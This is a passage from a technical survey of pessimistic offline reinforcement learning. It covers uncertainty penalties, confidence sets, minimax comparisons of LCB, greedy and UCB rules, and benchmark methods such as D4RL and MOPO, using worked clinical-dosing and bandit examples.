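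Suppose a bandit has normally distributed noise of variance 1. The best arm has a mean of 1 and so many draws that its average is practically exact, while 100 other arms have a mean of 0 and one draw each. The highest of those 100 draws is about 2.5 on average, so the greedy learner picks that arm and loses 1. This loss is the sum of a spurious correlation of 2.5, an intrinsic uncertainty of 0 and an optimization error of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

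Pessimism removes the spurious correlation if the penalty is what Jin and colleagues call an uncertainty quantifier. Let BV̂ be the true expected reward plus the expected next estimate, and let B̂V̂ be the learner's approximation of it from the data. A function Γ is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

|B̂V̂(s, a) − BV̂(s, a)| ≤ Γ(s, a)

for every state, action and step at once. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), subtracts Γ at each step. As with VI-LCB, the suboptimality is then at most twice the penalties along the optimal path, 2 Σ E_π*[Γ(s, a)], but this now holds for any kind of estimate with a valid Γ. The proof also allows the people who collected the data to choose actions by any rule, including one that changes with earlier results.

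### The penalty in a linear MDP

A linear MDP is a setting where such a Γ has a simple formula. Each state and action has a known vector φ(s, a) of d features, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. As a result, the expected reward plus next value is linear in φ for any value function whatsoever. The learner can therefore estimate it by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small charge for large weights. The penalty is

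Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + I

and the sum runs over the records for that step. In Bayesian terms, the square root is the posterior standard deviation of the prediction, given a standard normal prior on the weights and noise of variance 1. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the formula becomes β/√(N(s, a) + 1), so the count is a special case.

For example, suppose a treatment combines drugs A and B, and the two features in φ are each drug's share of what the patient absorbs. The distribution of the patient's condition next week is the average of the distributions for pure A and pure B, weighted by those shares. One clinic has 98 records of an even blend, φ = (0.5, 0.5). A second clinic has 49 records of pure A and 49 of pure B.

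| Treatment | Penalty ÷ β, blend-only clinic | Penalty ÷ β, pure-drug clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Even blend (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Blend (0.6, 0.4) | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Pure A (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The second clinic has never used the even blend, yet its penalty for the blend is the same as that of the clinic with 98 records of it. The blend-only clinic's data don't separate the effects of the two drugs, so its penalty for pure A is large. These penalties are valid only if the linear assumption is true. If the two drugs interact, the second clinic's penalty of 0.10 is far too small.

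Jin and colleagues prove that Γ is a valid quantifier when β is a constant times dH√log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of episodes. If the data cover the optimal policy's features, PEVI's loss is at most of order d^(3/2)H²/√K, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states. They also show that for every algorithm there is a linear MDP and a dataset where the expected ratio of the algorithm's loss to Σ E_π*[√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)] is at least some constant. PEVI's guarantee exceeds this lower bound by a factor of order β, which can be large. With 20 steps, 98 episodes, ξ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant set to 1, β is about 138 and the smallest penalty in the table is nearly 14, although no value can exceed 20.

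One factor of √d in β comes from using the same records to estimate both the next value and the current one. Splitting the episodes among the steps removes that factor, but each step then gets only 1/H of the data. PEVI is easy to compute, since it needs one regression per step.

### One consistent value function instead of a penalty at every point

Subtracting the penalty Γ from a linear function makes it nonlinear. This is harmless in a linear MDP, but with a general class of value functions, the penalized estimate may fall outside the class, which leaves the next regression without a guarantee. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by discarding the value functions that contradict the data and using the lowest prediction among the rest, without altering any of the functions.

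For a policy π and a class F of candidate value functions, the method works as follows.

1. For each f in F, compute the average squared gap between f(s, a) and the target r + γf(s′, π) over the n records.
2. Subtract the smallest average squared gap that any function in F achieves against the same targets. The result is the estimated Bellman error of f.
3. Keep every f whose Bellman error is at most a threshold ε.
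4. Score π by the lowest value that any remaining f gives it in the initial state.

The learner then returns the policy with the highest score. The subtraction in step 2 is necessary because the targets are random. If the target is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the correct prediction of 5 has an average squared gap of 25, and no predictor can get a smaller one.

The method assumes that F satisfies realizability and completeness. Realizability means that F contains the true value function of every policy under consideration. Completeness means that for every f in F, the true expected target r + γf(s′, π) is also in F, so that step 2 subtracts the right amount. Both can hold only approximately, but this adds error terms. Completeness is the more awkward assumption because adding functions to F can make it false, whereas adding them only makes realizability easier to satisfy.

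If both hold exactly, the loss relative to any policy π is at most of order

(V_max/(1 − γ)) √(C log(|F||Π|/δ)/n),

where V_max is the highest possible value, Π is the set of policies and δ is the accepted failure probability. The coefficient C is the largest ratio, over functions in F, between the mean squared Bellman error along π's path and that in the data. It is never larger than the corresponding ratio of visit frequencies, and it can be far smaller when no function in F distinguishes the two distributions. For the behavior policy C is 1, so the learned policy is at most slightly worse than the one that collected the data.

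The drug example shows why this is less cautious than PEVI. Suppose the blend-only clinic considers a policy under which half its patients absorb pure A and the other half pure B. PEVI subtracts 0.71β for each patient. But the clinic knows the results of the even blend well, so if A is worse than estimated, B must be better by nearly the same amount. A method that evaluates the whole policy with one set of weights therefore subtracts only 0.10β. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) describes the difference exactly for one-step problems like this one, where PEVI in effect picks a separate worst-case weight vector for each state.

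PEVI's extra caution makes its guarantee hold for every mix of future patients, while the joint evaluation depends on a known mix. If all the clinic's future patients absorbed pure A, the errors would no longer cancel.

With linear value functions, Xie and colleagues obtain an error bound of order √(d/n), compared with √(d²/n) for PEVI, so with 50 features they need about 50 times fewer records for the same error bound. This holds when the set of actions is finite and small. An earlier proof had a mistake, and correcting it directly would have made the bound depend on the number of actions, so they switched from greedy policies to smoother softmax policies.

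The algorithm is computationally demanding because step 4 has to score every policy in Π. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version that replaces the threshold with a penalty on Bellman error and gradually improves a single policy. This version runs efficiently if a solver can minimize the regularized loss over F, and with linear functions the loss is a simple quadratic. However, its error falls only as n^(−1/5) in general and n^(−1/3) in the linear case, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data in general and 8 times as much in the linear case, compared with 4 times for the original version.

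### The worst case over likely models

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, apply the same idea to world models. Their method, constrained pessimistic policy optimization (CPPO), starts with a class M of candidate transition models and keeps those whose average log-likelihood on the data is within ζ of the best. It then returns the policy with the highest worst-case value over the remaining models. The threshold is ζ = c₁ log(c₂|M|/δ)/n, where c₁ and c₂ are constants.

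Suppose 100 records show the standard dose, with 90 patients stable afterward, and no record shows the double dose. Six candidate models combine a stability rate of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5 for the standard dose with a rate of 0.95 or 0.1 for the double dose. With the constants set to 1 and δ = 0.05, ζ is 0.048. A standard-dose rate of 0.8 lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.037, which is within ζ, so it stays in the model set. A rate of 0.5 lowers it by 0.368 and is excluded. Both double-dose rates stay in because the records contain no data on that dose. The worst cases for a single decision are therefore 0.8 for the standard dose and 0.1 for the double dose, so CPPO picks the standard dose.

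If M contains the true model, the loss relative to any policy π is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

√(C log(|M|/δ)/n) / (1 − γ)².

Here C is the largest ratio, over models in M, of a model's mean squared error along π's path to its mean squared error in the data. Error is the distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one. The data need to cover only one good policy. The method needs no completeness assumption, since a learner with a model can compute the expected next value of any function. The comparison also includes policies that depend on the patient's history, such as raising the dose only after two bad weeks. This matters if the records cover a good policy of that kind but not the optimal one. However, realizability is usually a stronger assumption for a class of models than for a class of value functions.

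In structured problems, C can be much smaller than a ratio of visit frequencies:

- **Linear features.** The relevant ratio compares how strongly the policy and the data vary in each direction of feature space. For the clinic with only pure-drug records, a policy of even blends has an infinite ratio of visit frequencies but a feature ratio of 1.
- **Factored states.** If a state consists of 20 yes-or-no symptoms, there are about a million states. If each symptom depends only on two earlier symptoms and one of ten doses, the model has 1,600 parameters. The data then have to cover only the combinations of two symptoms and a dose that the good policy produces.
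- **Unknown features.** Uehara and Sun also prove a guarantee when the learner has to find the features itself. It additionally requires that the behavior policy take the good policy's actions often enough in each state.

This generality requires more data when there are few states. For an ordinary table of states, the CPPO bound requires on the order of S²AC/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) records, compared with SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) for VI-LCB with a Bernstein penalty. With 50 conditions, ten doses and γ = 0.95, the CPPO bound requires 10,000 times as many records.

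CPPO also has no efficient algorithm in general. Uehara and Sun suggest approximating it with methods for robust MDPs. But the likelihood threshold applies to the whole dataset, so a model that fits poorly in one state must fit better elsewhere. This violates rectangularity, the condition that lets a planner handle each state separately. Uehara and Sun leave a formal justification of the approximation to later work.

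### Posterior sampling without a penalty

To avoid the worst-case search, Uehara and Sun propose a Bayesian algorithm with no explicit pessimism. It draws a model from the posterior, shifts the policy slightly toward actions with above-average value in that model, and repeats with a fresh draw. The sampled models differ mainly where data are scarce, so the policy can't keep exploiting the errors of one model.

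A lower confidence bound appears only in the proof. Given the data, the sampled model and the true model have the same distribution. Any lower bound computed from the data therefore has the same expected value for the sampled model's best policy as for the true best policy. Subtracting and adding these equal terms in the gap between the two policies' true values leaves the same kind of error as in CPPO, which depends only on coverage of the optimal policy.

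The guarantee is weaker than CPPO's in three ways. It limits the expected loss over worlds drawn from the prior, so the loss in a particular world can be large. It applies to the best of the policies produced during the run, which an offline learner can't identify with certainty. Its coverage coefficient is also an average over the prior. If the prior gives a 10 percent chance that an unrecorded treatment is best, that average is infinite and the stated rate gives no bound. The more general inequality behind it still limits the contribution of such worlds to the expected loss to 10 percent of the highest possible value.

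Posterior sampling need not be cautious, although Uehara and Sun describe it as implicitly pessimistic. In the earlier bandit where arm 2's mean is either 0.25 or 0.9, the algorithm changes its policy slightly with each posterior draw. Over many draws, these changes follow the posterior average, so the algorithm settles on arm 2, as an agent that averages over the posterior would.

| Method | Main assumption | Error falls as | Computation |
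|---|---|---|---|
| PEVI (Jin and colleagues) | Linear MDP with known features | n^(−1/2) | One regression per step |
| Bellman-consistent pessimism (Xie and colleagues) | Realizable and complete value functions | n^(−1/2) | Has to score every policy |
| Its practical version | The same | n^(−1/5), or n^(−1/3) if linear | Efficient with a loss solver |
| CPPO (Uehara and Sun) | True model in the class | n^(−1/2) | No efficient general method |
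| Posterior sampling (Uehara and Sun) | Correct prior | n^(−1/2), averaged over the prior | Needs samples from the posterior |

### When a penalty is a worst case

Methods for large problems often subtract a penalty from the reward instead of searching a set of models. Suppose the true next-state distribution differs from the estimated one by at most σ(s, a) in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Replacing one distribution with the other then changes the expected next value by at most σ(s, a) times the range of possible values. Uehara and Sun note that subtracting Hσ(s, a) from the reward therefore gives a valid lower bound on a policy's value. This bound is usually more cautious than the true worst case, because it subtracts the largest loss that each error could cause.

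In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) explain how penalties and worst-case models are connected in common algorithms, although their own method removes the penalty. Many algorithms without a world model consider only actions that appear in the data when they estimate the next value. Ni and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving every unrecorded state-action pair the lowest possible reward, which is a hard worst case. This restriction treats a pair with one record the same as a pair with a thousand, so it doesn't protect against a single lucky draw.

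They relate reward penalties to soft-robust MDPs. In these, the minimum also runs over alternative models, but each alternative carries a charge that grows with its distance from the estimate. A standard form of this calculation is

min over p of { E_p[v] + τ KL(p‖q) } = −τ log E_q[exp(−v/τ)] ≈ mean of v − (variance of v)/(2τ),

where KL measures how far the distribution p departs from q, τ sets the charge, and the approximation holds for large τ. If q is the posterior over models and v is a policy's value in each model, the variance measures how much the models disagree. The soft worst case is then roughly an average minus an uncertainty penalty.

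For arm 2 in the bandit above, the soft worst case is 0.72 at τ = 1 and 0.40 at τ = 0.1, and it approaches the hard worst case of 0.25 as τ goes to zero. The agent therefore switches from arm 2 to arm 1 as τ falls, but the score changes gradually instead of jumping when one more model enters a set. However, if q is the estimated distribution of next states, a fixed τ also penalizes ordinary randomness, which more data would not remove.

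### How the shape of the confidence set changes the rate

In a linear bandit with contexts, the penalty and the worst case coincide exactly, which allowed Li, Ma and Srebro to compare sets of different shapes. They estimate the reward weights by least squares and keep every weight vector within a certain distance of the estimate, after rescaling by the data's covariance matrix Σ. The distance is an ℓp norm, so the set is a ball for p = 2 and a box for p = ∞. The loss is at most

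d^(1/p) √(8 log(d/δ)/n) · ‖v‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where v is the optimal policy's average feature vector multiplied by Σ^(−1/2). The ball gives Bellman-consistent pessimism, and the box generalizes the LCB rule for tables.

When d = 100 and v is a vector of length 1 along one coordinate, d^(1/p)‖v‖_q is 10 for the ball and 1 for the box, so the box needs a hundredth of the data for the same bound. If v is spread evenly over all 100 coordinates, both values are 10. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the box's bound is never worse. Li, Ma and Srebro also prove that the box is the only shape in this family that achieves the best possible rate for every q at once. In their simulations with 100 features, the ball also fails to take advantage of the easy cases.

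However, the result depends on the choice of coordinates for the features. Rotating the features leaves the problem unchanged, but it can change ‖v‖₁, and therefore the box's bound, by a factor of up to √d. A box is a good choice when the coordinates represent separate things, such as different drugs, but its advantage may disappear after an arbitrary rotation.

### Policy learning without overlap

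All the methods so far assume something about the form of the values or the transitions. For one-step decisions, a learner doesn't need such an assumption if it knows how the actions in the data were chosen. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner knows the propensity e(x, a), the probability that the behavior policy gave treatment a to a patient with characteristics x. The learner can then estimate a policy's value from the records in which the patient got the treatment the policy would choose, weighting each by 1/e(x, a) to make up for treatments that were rarely given.

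Standard methods pick the policy with the highest such estimate, and their guarantees require uniform overlap, meaning that every treatment has a reasonable chance for every patient. A rare treatment produces huge weights, so its estimate can be very high by luck. Jin, Ren and colleagues subtract a penalty from each policy's estimate, roughly

(β/T) √( Σ 1/e(xₜ, π(xₜ)) ),

where T is the number of records. (The full penalty takes the largest of this and two related terms.) With 10,000 records, it is about 0.014β for a policy whose treatments always had a 50 percent chance, and 0.32β for one whose treatments had a 0.1 percent chance.

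The loss is at most twice the penalty of the best policy, regardless of the other policies' overlap. If the best policy's treatments always have a propensity of at least C₀, the loss is at most of order √(D/(C₀T)), up to logarithmic factors. D is the Natarajan dimension of the policy class, a measure of how many patients its policies can treat independently. If the best policy has poor overlap, the learner still does nearly as well as any good policy with better overlap.

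The constants are again too large to use directly. For two treatments, D = 10, propensities of 50 percent and a 5 percent chance of failure, the theorem needs about 31 million records to guarantee a loss below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin, Ren and colleagues therefore choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation. The exact optimization is also difficult, so they use an approximate search over decision trees. In their simulations and on 33 real datasets, pessimism improved policy learning.

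The results extend to data from experiments that change their treatment probabilities as data arrive. These experiments assign poor treatments less and less often, which violates uniform overlap. The loss still falls as T^(−1/2) if the best treatments keep a minimum propensity, however fast the propensities of the others shrink. The theorems require exact propensities, which a randomized trial or a recommendation system can record, but a hospital seldom knows the probability that a doctor would have chosen a different dose.

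## Proofs of what pessimism cannot guarantee from a fixed dataset

The guarantees so far compare a pessimistic learner with a policy that the data cover well. They do not establish whether pessimism beats other ways of using the same data when the best action may be one that rarely appears in it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that, for bandits, pessimism and optimism have the same worst-case performance up to a logarithmic factor.

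### One family of rules, from pessimism to optimism

Their dataset contains nᵢ draws of each arm i, and the analysis treats these counts as fixed. The true means lie between 0 and 1, and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. A rule in their family gives each arm the index

(average reward of arm i) + α/√nᵢ

and picks the arm with the highest index. With k arms, every average lies within w/√nᵢ of its true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, where w = √(2 log(k/δ)). Setting α = −w therefore gives the LCB rule. Setting α = 0 gives the greedy rule, which picks the highest average, and α = w gives the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which online learners use to explore.

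For any rule at all, there is a problem on which the expected loss is at least a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest count. (The full lower bound is the maximum over m of √(max(1, log m)/n_m), with the arms sorted from fewest draws to most.) For every α between −w and w, the loss is at most

12 √(log(k/δ)/n_min)

on every problem, for a suitable δ. The two bounds differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor. Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are therefore all nearly minimax optimal, which means that their worst-case loss has almost the lowest possible order.

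If each arm's average is within w/√nᵢ of its true mean and the rule shifts that average by at most w/√nᵢ, then each index is within 2w/√n_min of the true mean. The chosen arm has the highest index, so its true mean is at most 4w/√n_min below the best one, which proves the upper bound. The proof holds whichever direction the rule shifts each average.

### The class of problems decides the winner

This is compatible with the proofs that favor LCB, including the one in which the greedy rule fails however large the dataset is. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) explain in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that the proofs take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues fix C*, which measures how well the data cover the best policy, and consider only problems consistent with it. Xiao and colleagues fix how many times each arm was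 sampled and allow any arm to be the best.

For example, suppose arm A has a million draws, so its average is practically exact, and arm B has 25 draws with noise of variance 1, so its average has a standard error of 0.2. With α = −2, the LCB rule subtracts 0.4 from B's average and almost nothing from A's. With α = 2, the UCB rule adds the same amounts. The table gives each rule's largest expected loss over all possible gaps between the two means.

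| Rule | When A is best | When B is best | Over both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB (α = −2) | 0.0007 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Greedy (α = 0) | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| UCB (α = 2) | 0.21 | 0.0007 | 0.21 |

C* is about 1 when A is best and about 40,000 when B is best. A proof that requires C* to be at most 2, or even 1,000, therefore covers only the first column, where LCB's worst loss is about 300 times smaller than UCB's. Without that requirement, LCB and UCB tie, and the greedy rule does about six times better than either. The minimax theorem does not account for factors of this size.

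The same is true of problems with many steps. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two classes of MDPs with episodes of H steps. If the data cover every state and action with probability at least d, the best possible loss after n episodes is of order √(H³/(nd)), and planning with the plain estimates achieves it. If the data need only cover the optimal policy, the best possible loss is of order √(H³SC*/n), where S is the number of states.

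### Two mirror cases

Xiao and colleagues also bound the loss of each rule on individual problems. Number the arms from best to worst, and let Δᵢ be the amount by which arm i falls short of the best arm. Then

LCB's loss ≤ minᵢ { Δᵢ + √(8 log(k/δ)/nᵢ) } + δ,

UCB's loss ≤ minᵢ { Δᵢ + max over j > i of √(8 log(k/δ)/nⱼ) } + δ.

LCB needs one good arm with many draws, while UCB needs many draws of every arm worse than some good arm, because even one rarely drawn bad arm can have a high upper bound. The greedy rule's bound requires both conditions.

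Suppose a hospital's doctors gave only treatments that work well. LCB picks one of those, while UCB picks an untried treatment, which may be bad. If the doctors instead gave only poor treatments and all the untried ones are better, LCB still picks a poor treatment, while UCB is certain to pick a better one.

Xiao and colleagues confirmed both cases in simulations with 100 arms whose means were spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 500 runs for each dataset size. LCB had the lowest loss in two settings where one arm supplied 30 percent of the draws and the others shared the rest equally. That arm was the best in one setting and the tenth best in the other. UCB had the lowest loss in two other settings, one where the best arm supplied just 0.01 percent of the draws and one where the ten best arms were very rare.

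However, optimism can do worse than pessimism even when a good arm is missing from the data. In an example from Sentenac and colleagues, ten arms with a mean of 0.5 have 200 draws each and ten other arms have none. Nine of the untried arms have a mean of 0.25 and one has a mean of 0.75. For a single decision, LCB earns 0.5 on average, while UCB with random tie-breaking picks any of the untried arms with equal probability and earns 0.3. When Sentenac and colleagues let both rules continue to learn online, LCB was still ahead after 200 rounds, but UCB was ahead after 2,000 because it had time to find the good arm. An offline learner can't keep exploring, so optimism helps it only if the untried arms are mostly better than the familiar ones.

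### How often pessimism wins

To argue that LCB's favorable case is the more common one, Xiao and colleagues draw the set of well-covered arms at random. Suppose m of the k arms have unlimited draws, the others have one draw each, and every choice of the m arms is equally likely. Their Proposition 1 states that LCB's upper bound is smaller than UCB's with probability at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

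The only exception is when the m covered arms are exactly the m worst. The probability is 1/2 for two arms with one covered, 5/6 for four arms with two covered, and about 1 − 10⁻²⁹ for 100 arms with 50 covered.

This compares bounds, and UCB's bound can be very loose. If the worst arm has only one draw, the bound only guarantees that UCB does no worse than always picking the worst arm. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared actual losses on up to 10,000 random problems for each number of arms. The share of problems on which LCB beat both other rules quickly approached 1 as the number of arms grew. With two arms, LCB and UCB each won on about half of the problems.

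The simulations remove the doubt about loose bounds, but they still assume random coverage. When 50 of 100 arms are covered at random, the best covered arm ranks about second overall on average, so the data almost always include a very good arm. Coverage in real records is seldom random. If a new drug is better than every drug in the records, it is missing because it is new, and the proposition gives no reason to expect such cases to be rare.

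### No rule is optimal on every problem

In online bandits, once researchers exclude algorithms that adapt too little, some algorithms achieve nearly the best possible long-run cumulative regret on each individual problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that nothing similar exists for a fixed dataset. They consider all rules whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the minimum, and find the lowest loss that any of these rules achieves on each problem. No rule stays within a constant factor of that lowest loss on every problem.

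The proof uses two mirror-image problems with two arms: arm 1 is better in the first, and arm 2 is better by the same amount in the second. A rule that favors arm 1, choosing it unless arm 2's average is higher by some margin of order 1/√n_min, is still minimax optimal and makes fewer mistakes than the greedy rule on the first problem. A rule that favors arm 2 in the same way has the same advantage on the second problem. No rule can favor both arms, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about distinguishing two hypotheses, shows that the greedy rule is the best compromise. Even so, the greedy rule's loss exceeds the yardstick by a factor that grows at least exponentially in √n_min.

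Xiao and colleagues conclude that any rule that is optimal on one problem suffers "arbitrarily larger regret" on another. The ratio of regrets can be that large, but the losses in their proof are minute. With 100 draws of each arm and true means of 1 and 0, the greedy rule picks the wrong arm in about 8 of every 10 trillion datasets. A rule that leans toward the better arm by 0.1 errs about 200 times less often, but both error rates are too small for the difference to guide a choice between the rules. The theorem rules out a single standard of optimality for all problems, but the losses that matter in practice arise when some arm has few draws, as in the table above.

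### A criterion that singles out pessimism

Since worst-case loss doesn't distinguish the rules, Xiao and colleagues propose a weighted-minimax criterion. It divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of predicting the best arm's value and takes the worst case. The difficulty is the smallest expected error a good estimator could achieve in predicting that value, even if it knew which arm was best. Under this criterion, LCB's score is at most of order √(log n), where n is the total number of draws. The scores of the greedy rule and UCB can be larger than LCB's by any factor. For example, suppose the best arm leads by 0.1 and the other arm has a single draw. As the number of draws of the best arm grows, the difficulty falls toward zero, but the greedy rule still loses at least 0.046 on average.

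Whether this justifies pessimism depends on what the weight measures. Xiao and colleagues prove that the difficulty is of order 1/√n*, where n* is the best arm's count, so dividing by it multiplies each loss by about √n*. LCB's loss is at most twice its penalty on the best arm, which is also of order 1/√n* up to a logarithmic factor. The criterion therefore gives the least weight to losses when the best arm has few samples, which is exactly when LCB is likely to have a loss.

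In the example with a million draws of A and 25 of B, the weight is 1,000 when A is best and 5 when B is best. LCB's worst weighted loss is about 1, compared with 34 for the greedy rule and 210 for UCB. One could equally well weight each problem by the square root of the smallest count among the arms other than the best one. This swaps the two weights in the example, so UCB would score about 1 and LCB 210. By the bound above, UCB's score under this reversed criterion is also limited to a logarithmic factor in general.

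Anyone who adopts the weighting has already decided that missing a rarely tried best action matters less than missing a familiar one, even though the weighting is defined without reference to LCB. Jin, Yang and Wang's lower bound for linear MDPs involves the same decision, because it divides the loss by the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. Xiao and colleagues claim only to have characterized pessimism. They also note that pessimism follows from axioms about a decision maker who dislikes uncertainty, but these axioms describe a preference and don't show that acting on it reduces the loss.

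A better argument compares the learner with current practice. Sentenac and colleagues measure how far a rule falls below the behavior policy's average reward. For a single decision, ignoring constants and logarithms, their upper bound on LCB's shortfall is Σ√nᵢ/n, while UCB can fall short by 1/√n_min. In the example, these values are 0.001 and 0.2. If every arm has the same count, the two values are equal and LCB has no advantage.

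A hospital that must not do worse than its present doctors has a reason, independent of confidence bounds, to care about this measure. The measure isn't sufficient alone, because a program that copied the doctors would have a shortfall of zero and never improve. Copying can lose a constant amount relative to the best arm even when every arm has many draws, whereas LCB is minimax optimal by that comparison too. With unbalanced data, someone who wants protection against both doing worse than the doctors and falling far short of the best arm has good reason to prefer LCB to copying, the greedy rule and UCB.

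Other reasonable criteria favor the greedy rule. In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) judge a choice by the smallest amount that its loss stays below with, say, 90 percent posterior probability. Suppose the agent knows arm 1's value exactly, and arm 2's posterior mean is three standard deviations higher. An LCB rule that subtracts slightly more than three standard deviations picks arm 1, although arm 2 is better with 99.9 percent probability. By this criterion, the loss is about 4.3 standard deviations for arm 1 and zero for arm 2. In their simulations, Petrik and colleagues found no penalty size for which LCB beat the greedy rule, but the learner had a correct prior, which a hospital would not have. They also show that LCB is the right kind of rule for a different goal, maximizing the reward that the agent can count on with high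 probability.

### No single penalty size suits all data

Someone who accepts the restriction to well-covered policies still has to choose the size of the penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, in bandits, no single size is best for every C*.

When C* is below 2, copying the most common arm fails only if chance leaves the best arm with at most half of the N draws. The probability of that is at most e^(−cN), where

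c = ½ log(C*/2) + ½ log(C*/(2(C* − 1))).

For C* = 1.5, c is about 0.059, so the expected loss is below 0.003 with 100 draws and below 10⁻²⁵ with 1,000. If C* is above 2, the most common arm may be the wrong one, in which case more data makes this rule more likely to choose it.

LCB's penalty for arm a is √(L/N(a)), where N(a) is the number of draws of that arm. As L goes to zero, the rule becomes greedy. As L grows without limit, it picks the most common arm, so LCB includes copying as an extreme case. L would have to grow as a power of N to match the exponentially small error at C* = 1.5. At C* = 6, however, there is a bandit on which LCB loses at least a constant times √(L/N), so with L growing this way, its loss would shrink more slowly than the usual 1/√N rate.

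The proof uses two bandits with two arms each. In the first bandit, C* is 1.5, the best arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other arm gives 0 or 1 with a slightly lower mean. A small penalty sometimes leads to choosing the worse arm because its sample average is high by chance. In the second bandit, C* is 6, the best arm is rare in the data and has random rewards, and the common arm always gives slightly less than the best arm's mean. A large penalty outweighs the best arm's advantage. The table gives approximate losses for 1,000 draws, with the gap between the arms chosen to maximize each loss.

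| Rule | C* = 1.5 | C* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| LCB, L = 4.1 (δ = 1/N) | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| LCB, L = 100 | below 0.000001 | 0.35 |
| Most common arm | below 10⁻²⁵ | 0.5 |

The larger penalty reduces the loss by at most 0.0006 on the near-expert data but increases it by 0.3 on the other data. A user who doesn't know C* should therefore choose the smaller penalty, even though it doesn't achieve the best rate for C* = 1.5.

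The conflict does not arise in contextual bandits with at least two states, because LCB already matches the lower bound there. The S/N term in that bound means that no method can achieve an exponentially small error.

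## Benchmark experiments with penalized models and values

Most of the guarantees so far need an error bound that holds at every state and action, and nobody knows how to compute a reliable one for a neural network. Researchers who train neural networks on fixed datasets use approximate penalties instead and test them, nearly always in a simulator.

### What the benchmarks measure

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. It pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators for testing the learned policies. The most common tasks are Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in which a simulated body earns rewards for moving forward. Their data come from an untrained policy ("random"), a partly trained one ("medium"), everything that policy experienced during training ("medium-replay"), or an equal mix of expert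 and poorer runs ("medium-expert"). Other tasks involve mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen, traffic and driving. Several test stitching, where the data show how to get from A to B and from B to C, and the agent has to work out how to get from A to C.

To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale each policy's average return:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

If random actions earn 20 points and an expert earns 3,220, a policy that earns 1,620 scores 50. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference expert isn't always optimal.

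A simulator makes it easy to measure how good a policy is. With a real system, researchers must collect new data or estimate the policy's value from old records, and such estimates can be very noisy. Fu and colleagues cite a 2017 advertising contest in which the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline despite an enormous dataset.

The scores only partly test pessimism. They average over runs in one environment, whereas pessimism is supposed to limit losses in every plausible one. Fu and colleagues also point out that D4RL does not cover random environments, such as markets or healthcare, in depth. The walking simulators are deterministic, so a penalty that does not distinguish randomness from ignorance can still do well there. D4RL is still widely used, and 31 of the 338 datasets in the public collection *Minari* (2026) come from it.

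### MOPO: a penalty on predicted spread

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy inside a learned world model and subtracts a penalty from every simulated reward. If the penalty is large enough to cover the model's error, a policy's penalized value is a lower bound on its true value, as Uehara and Sun also note. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learned next-state distribution is within u(s, a) of the true one in total variation, a penalty of λu(s, a) with λ = γ/(1 − γ) is sufficient. As with VI-LCB, the resulting policy falls short of any other by at most twice the other policy's total discounted penalty, though here that total is computed in the learned model. However, this λ is very large when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.05 would subtract about 5 from a reward that can't exceed 1.

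In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ and replace u with an estimate that has no guarantee. They train several neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward. The penalized reward is

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖,

where r̂ is the predicted reward and Σᵢ holds the standard deviations that network i predicts. The penalty is therefore proportional to the largest spread that any single network predicts. It does not measure how much the networks disagree. The difference shows up in two invented cases with two networks, each predicting a single number with its standard deviation.

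| Case | Network 1 | Network 2 | MOPO's u | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action, outcome 0 or 10 by coin flip | 5 ± 5 | 5 ± 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar action, both networks overconfident | 0 ± 1 | 10 ± 1 | 1 | 10 |

MOPO penalizes the familiar gamble five times as heavily as the unfamiliar action. Yu and colleagues intended u to capture both randomness and lack of data, but more data would not reduce the penalty on the gamble. In a deterministic simulator, a large predicted spread usually means that a network fits the data poorly, so randomness and lack of data are harder to confuse.

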